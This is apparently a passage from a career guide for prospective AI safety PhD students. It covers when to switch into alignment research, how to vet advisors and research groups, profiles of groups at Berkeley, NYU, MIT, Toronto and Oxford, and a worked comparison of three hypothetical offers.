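Gleave is less worried about early projects outside safety, because he sees them as training. He and his colleagues recommend that a new student first learn to carry out projects well, with a lot of detailed feedback, while reading about safety and keeping a list of ideas. After a year or two, the student works mainly on their own ideas, choosing ones that are relevant to safety and that the advisor also thinks are strong. Later, they try to develop their own research agenda.

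This timetable fits an American PhD better than a British one. Two years of training leaves about four years of a six-year American degree, but only one or two of a British one. Lewis Hammond, who was about halfway through a British PhD at the time of the panel, thought the degree was much too short and said it was very hard to extend.

In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith worries that people who build skills for a couple of years may not then move to the most valuable alignment work they could do, because they can easily convince themselves that their current work is helping. He was writing about engineering jobs, and thought this could happen even at labs that claim to focus on safety.

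A PhD student can change topic without losing income, whereas those engineers would take a large pay cut to leave industry for a PhD. But a dissertation and a grant can tie a student to a subject in ways that a job does not. Gleave's sequence offers some protection if the student follows all of it, because several safety proposals written by the end of the second year give them something to switch to. If they have written none by then, they have probably started to drift away from safety, even if their training has been good.

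Shah switched later than Gleave's timetable suggests. He began his PhD in program synthesis, which is about getting computers to write programs automatically. According to Machine Ethics' *AI alignment with Rohin Shah*, he became convinced that building safe AI was really important and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year. There he studied how to specify good behavior to an AI system with little human effort. By his sixth year, he was best known for a weekly alignment newsletter with more than 1,600 subscribers. He was still able to build a career in safety after three years in another field, but he needed a long degree and a group that would take him.

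Another student switched in the second year, under more difficult circumstances. The student was researching molecules for an advisor who disagreed about the importance of preparing safety measures for more advanced AI and seemed unlikely to support a change. Leaving meant giving up a paid research position, with no promise of funding after the summer and possibly serious debt. Before deciding, the student developed a safety idea, tested it in experiments and used it to apply for a summer internship at CHAI. The student also consulted the university's confidential advice services and safety researchers in several countries, and imagined that the switch had gone wrong a year later to work out what might have caused it.

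The student said the conversation went better than expected. The advisor argued against the decision and against alignment research in general, but did not take the decision personally and accepted that it was the student's to make. The student got the internship and found a new advisor.

These cases are encouraging, but students whose switch failed are less likely to write about it. The second-year student had to change advisors to change topic, which would have been much harder in a department where no other professor was interested. About a year later, the student advised others to start alignment research in their free time, use the results to get funding for full-time work, and choose dissertation committee members who are easy to get along with and open to long-term concerns about AI.

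## How to check an advisor and a group: Berkeley, NYU and others

A student who changes advisors can lose their funding and a reference, so it is much better to spot a problem before accepting an offer. 80,000 Hours warns that it can be really difficult to tell in advance whether an advisor is a good choice. Gleave and colleagues suggest asking how good the advisor is as a researcher and as a mentor, how interested they are in AI safety, and how much flexibility the student would have to choose projects. An applicant can partly answer the questions about research and safety from public sources before applying. Most of the evidence about mentoring and flexibility comes from the advisor's students, who are easier to approach after an offer.

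### What to check before applying

The professor's papers from the last two or three years are the best place to start. An applicant can count how many have one of the professor's students as first author. If hardly any do, the professor may be doing research mainly with people outside the group. It also counts against an advisor if the papers report higher scores without trying to explain them, or if none of them would interest a safety researcher.

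The next check is what former students do now. Many research groups list their graduates, but few list the students who left without a degree. An applicant can find some of them by checking the list for the first authors on the group's papers from five or six years ago. One missing name means little, but several are a reason to ask questions later. If all the graduates' dissertations develop the same method, the advisor probably chose the topics.

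The applicant also needs to know whether the professor is taking students. A professor who is on leave or has stopped recruiting is not a realistic choice. The best source is usually a dated notice on the professor's own website.

Writing to the professor may not help. Rachel Freedman told the AI Safety Support panel that some professors do not want to hear from applicants before the university has admitted them, and that their websites usually say so. In NYU's *Prospective Students*, a professor who advises in three departments asks applicants not to email about admissions, because committees in each department decide. So an unanswered email is not evidence of a bad mentor. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post for junior safety researchers, however, describes many good conversations with professors while applying, which helped its author work out what to study.

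### What to ask after an offer

80,000 Hours advises applicants to contact a supervisor's current or former students and ask them frank questions. Former students can usually speak more freely than those who still depend on the advisor. Someone who left the group early may know the most about its problems, though they may also be the most bitter.

Questions about events get more useful answers than questions about whether the advisor is supportive. An applicant could ask:

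- How many times did you meet your advisor alone last month?
- Who thought of your current project?
- When did your advisor last talk you out of an idea, and why?
- What happened the last time a result didn't hold up?

It counts against the advisor if students can't remember their last meeting, or if fourth-year students still work only on projects the advisor gave them. The advisor should be ruled out if the answer to the last question suggests the group hid the failure.

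Gleave and colleagues recommend visiting the lab. Lewis Hammond told the panel that he should have talked more to others in his future lab, including the postdocs. An applicant should find out who would supervise them from week to week and how long that person will stay. For example, the postdoctoral fellowships described in CHAI's *Work With Us* last two years, with a possible extension to three. A new PhD student who relied on one of these fellows would probably need another mentor halfway through the degree.

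A student visiting the department can also find out whether anyone else there cares about safety. Gleave and colleagues suggest a reading group where one person explains and defends another researcher's agenda and the others debate it. If nobody in the department would join one, the student will have to practice judging safety research elsewhere.

The last check is to ask the advisor directly about a safety project, preferably with a one-page proposal. A good advisor will probably raise objections and suggest a smaller first experiment. An advisor who approves it without questions may not care about it, and one who offers to discuss it after the grant ends may expect the student to spend three years on other work. If the advisor promises freedom but the students say they have none, the students are more likely to be right.

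Gleave and colleagues also advise applicants at high risk of mental health problems to choose their program and advisor especially carefully. These applicants could ask what the advisor did when a student became ill or fell behind.

### Berkeley

The best-known safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It aims to develop AI systems that are provably beneficial to people. CHAI does not admit PhD students itself. Students apply to a Berkeley graduate program and may mention the center, but CHAI does not comment on applications and will discuss supervision only after admission.

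CHAI's *Our People* lists five Berkeley computer scientists among the center's faculty: Russell, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang. Four of the other faculty members teach at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton. The five at Berkeley can all supervise PhD students, but the list doesn't show who will take new ones in the 2026–27 admissions cycle. Parts of it are years old, and one entry describes a July 2018 move to Princeton as still to come. Pierson's recruiting notice and Chang's, which *PhD opportunities in Berkeley* reposted, are both for students starting in fall 2025, so applicants need to check each professor's own website.

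An affiliation with CHAI is also weak evidence of interest in safety. Pierson studies inequality and healthcare, and Chang works on public health and human behavior. Abbeel works mainly on robotics and machine learning, and his research description lists AI safety last. A student worried about advanced AI would have more in common with Russell, whose stated concerns include the long-term future of AI.

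Accounts of flexibility at CHAI are very positive. Freedman said in 2021 that CHAI was more or less a collection of "half-formed PhD student research agendas". Learning from human feedback was among the most popular topics, but at least one person worked on interpretability and at least one on game theory. Gleave, a PhD student there from 2017 to 2023, recalled having almost complete control over how he spent his time. He also had an advisor who wanted high-quality research, not just publications.

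Students had freedom but poor facilities. Freedman described a shortage of desks and unusable Wi-Fi, and thought her department was among the most underfunded at any American public university for its number of students. Richer universities such as Stanford had given students more support during the pandemic. But she doubted that knowing this would have changed her decision. Both accounts are several years old and come from people who did well at CHAI, so an applicant should also talk to someone who joined in the last two or three years.

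CHAI lists 15 former Berkeley PhD students. Five work at nonprofits concerned with AI safety, five at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, and three are professors at Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Where the list gives dates, their PhDs took about four to seven years. This is a strong record for a group that gives students so much freedom, although Berkeley can choose from very strong applicants.

Jacob Steinhardt, an associate professor of statistics at Berkeley, runs a group separate from CHAI. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists robustness, security, learning human values and the science of deep learning among his topics. CHAI's list of topics has more on decision theory, game theory and the structure of human preferences. A student who wants to study why trained models fail would probably fit better with Steinhardt, while one who wants to model what people value might prefer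 CHAI.

Steinhardt is also chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that builds public tools for understanding and debugging AI systems. Applicants should ask how he divides his time and whether he will take students in fall 2027. According to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, he designed MMLU, a very common capabilities benchmark, and wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research plan for the field. He had co-authors on both. His record is a good reason not to reject an advisor for having worked on a single capabilities benchmark.

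### NYU

80,000 Hours' list *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* includes Samuel Bowman and He He, both of New York University (NYU). Only He He looks like a realistic choice for a new student.

Bowman writes on his website that he works on safety at Anthropic, is on long-term leave from NYU and led its Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024. In July 2026, NYU (2026) named him, He He and Mengye Ren as the group's leaders, but his own account is better evidence of whether he can supervise anyone. NYU's announcement also called He He an assistant professor, while NYU Center for Data Science's *He He* lists her as an associate professor, so the university may have reused an old description.

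Early in his leave, Bowman was still advising research at NYU. But in NYU's *Advising and Admissions*, he told applicants that he was not recruiting students for 2023–24 or 2024–25, and suggested other members of the Alignment Research Group. He now calls the leave long-term, so applicants can't count on him as their main advisor in fall 2027 or plan a degree around working with him, though he might still be useful as a contact or outside collaborator.

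He He's PhD students include Haolin Yang, whom Tal Linzen also advises. Yang's research is about understanding and controlling the internal mechanisms of large language models, according to the NYU Center for Data Science page *Haolin Yang*. Ren is the third leader NYU named, and applicants should ask both He He and Ren whether they have places for 2027.

He He's former students have found good research jobs. According to *PhD students*, a list on her website, three people who finished PhDs in 2024 went to Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and three former postdocs became professors. At least two of the three PhD graduates had more than one advisor, as Yang does. A second advisor gives a student another opinion and some protection if one advisor leaves, but both may need to agree to a change of topic. It would be worth asking Yang how having more than one advisor works.

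Her interest in safety is less clear from public sources. She says she has recently worked on understanding language models, making them more trustworthy and studying how people interact with them. The NYU Alignment Research Group says it aims to address longer-term concerns about very capable AI systems through experiments with language models. These aims overlap, but an applicant who wants to work on a particular risk should ask whether she would supervise that work.

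The group's funding doesn't settle the question of flexibility either. The group can spend the $25,000 Microsoft gift announced in July as it likes, but that is less than a year's pay for one National Science Foundation fellow, so most students will still depend on other money.

### MIT, Toronto and Oxford

Students who like CHAI's approach can also look at the groups its graduates run. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whom Russell, Abbeel and Dragan advised at Berkeley, heads MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. The group studies how people and AI systems interact, including how systems learn what people value, and works on policy.

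A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* called the University of Toronto especially strong on safety, but advised applicants to think more about advisors than universities. 80,000 Hours lists Roger Grosse, Colin Raffel and Zhijing Jin as possible supervisors there. Applicants should check whether each is still there and recruiting.

At Oxford, TSG Lab's *Vacancies* directs PhD applicants to the university's Technical AI Governance Programme, which funds research that combines technical safety with governance. The lab calls this one of the few ways to fully fund such work at Oxford, and especially recommends it to overseas students worried about fees. A student who might later want to switch to purely technical research should ask whether the funding would allow it.

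### Why lists of supervisors go out of date

When Gleave wrote his first guide in 2020, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was an obvious place for a student worried about advanced AI. The institute closed on April 16, 2024, after 19 years, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute* (2024). Professors also move to companies, as Bowman did, or to other universities, so lists of advisors and groups go out of date.

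80,000 Hours lists 58 people by research area, including 13 under truthful and honest AI, 11 under interpretability and only two under multi-agent alignment. The list gives each person's university but not whether they are recruiting. It has no date and doesn't seem to be kept fully up to date. Besides Bowman, it includes Greg Durrett, whom it places at the University of Texas at Austin, although he now takes students at NYU through both computer science and data science.

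The nonprofit Arkose built a more useful database, which lets applicants search for professors who are looking for PhD students. But in 2025, Arkose announced that it was closing for lack of funding and would update the database less often. Arkose's page linking to the database, *Learn more context on large-scale risks from advanced AI*, dates from May 27, 2025. So an "open position" in the database may be from an earlier admissions cycle.

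Both lists are still good for finding names. Applicants should check a promising professor's own website and, after receiving an offer, ask whether the professor expects to stay at the university. No professor can promise to stay for five years, but a responsible one can explain who would supervise and pay the students if the professor left.

### Choosing between three offers

Suppose a student wants to become a research lead but has not settled on a safety topic. They have three hypothetical offers, each with five years of pay.

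| | Famous advisor | Attentive advisor | Safety specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's rank | Top 5 | About 40th | About 20th |
| Time alone with the student | 30 minutes a month | 1 hour a week | 1 hour a week |
| Recent papers | Mostly higher benchmark scores | Why models fail on unfamiliar data | One method for overseeing AI |
| Source of pay | Grant for better coding agents | Broad grant on reliability | Grant for that one method |
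| Students' experience | Choose from the advisor's projects | Two of six have changed topic | Nobody has changed topic |

On these facts, the student should choose the attentive advisor. At 50 weeks a year, weekly meetings would total 250 hours over five years. The famous advisor would provide 30 hours, about a quarter of Gleave's suggested minimum. The attentive advisor's students have also changed topic, which is better evidence than a promise. The main drawbacks are that the department has fewer strong researchers to learn from and that its name will help less with academic jobs. The student would also need a mentor elsewhere to judge whether the work matters for safety.

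The famous advisor would become the better choice if a good postdoc could meet the student every week for at least three years and the student had a fellowship that paid for safety work. The student would need both, because without the fellowship they would still have to work on the grant's topic, and without the postdoc they would have freedom but little training. Even with both, the student should find someone in the group who has led a safety project before choosing this advisor.

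Whether to choose the specialist depends on the student's own views. 80,000 Hours notes that safety researchers strongly disagree about which approaches will work, so a student with no opinion would be betting five years on the specialist's opinion. If the student had spent a summer testing the method and still thought it was among the best, the fixed agenda would be much less of a drawback. The specialist would also appeal more to a student who expected transformative AI within about five years, because that student could start safety research immediately.

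Bad news about the attentive advisor could also change the decision. If students say that half of the weekly meetings never happen, or if the advisor is about to join a company and nobody else in the department could take over, the specialist is probably the better choice, since the student would at least get regular training on a safety problem. If former students separately report that the attentive advisor published results the group knew were wrong, the student should turn down the offer, no matter how much meeting time it includes.
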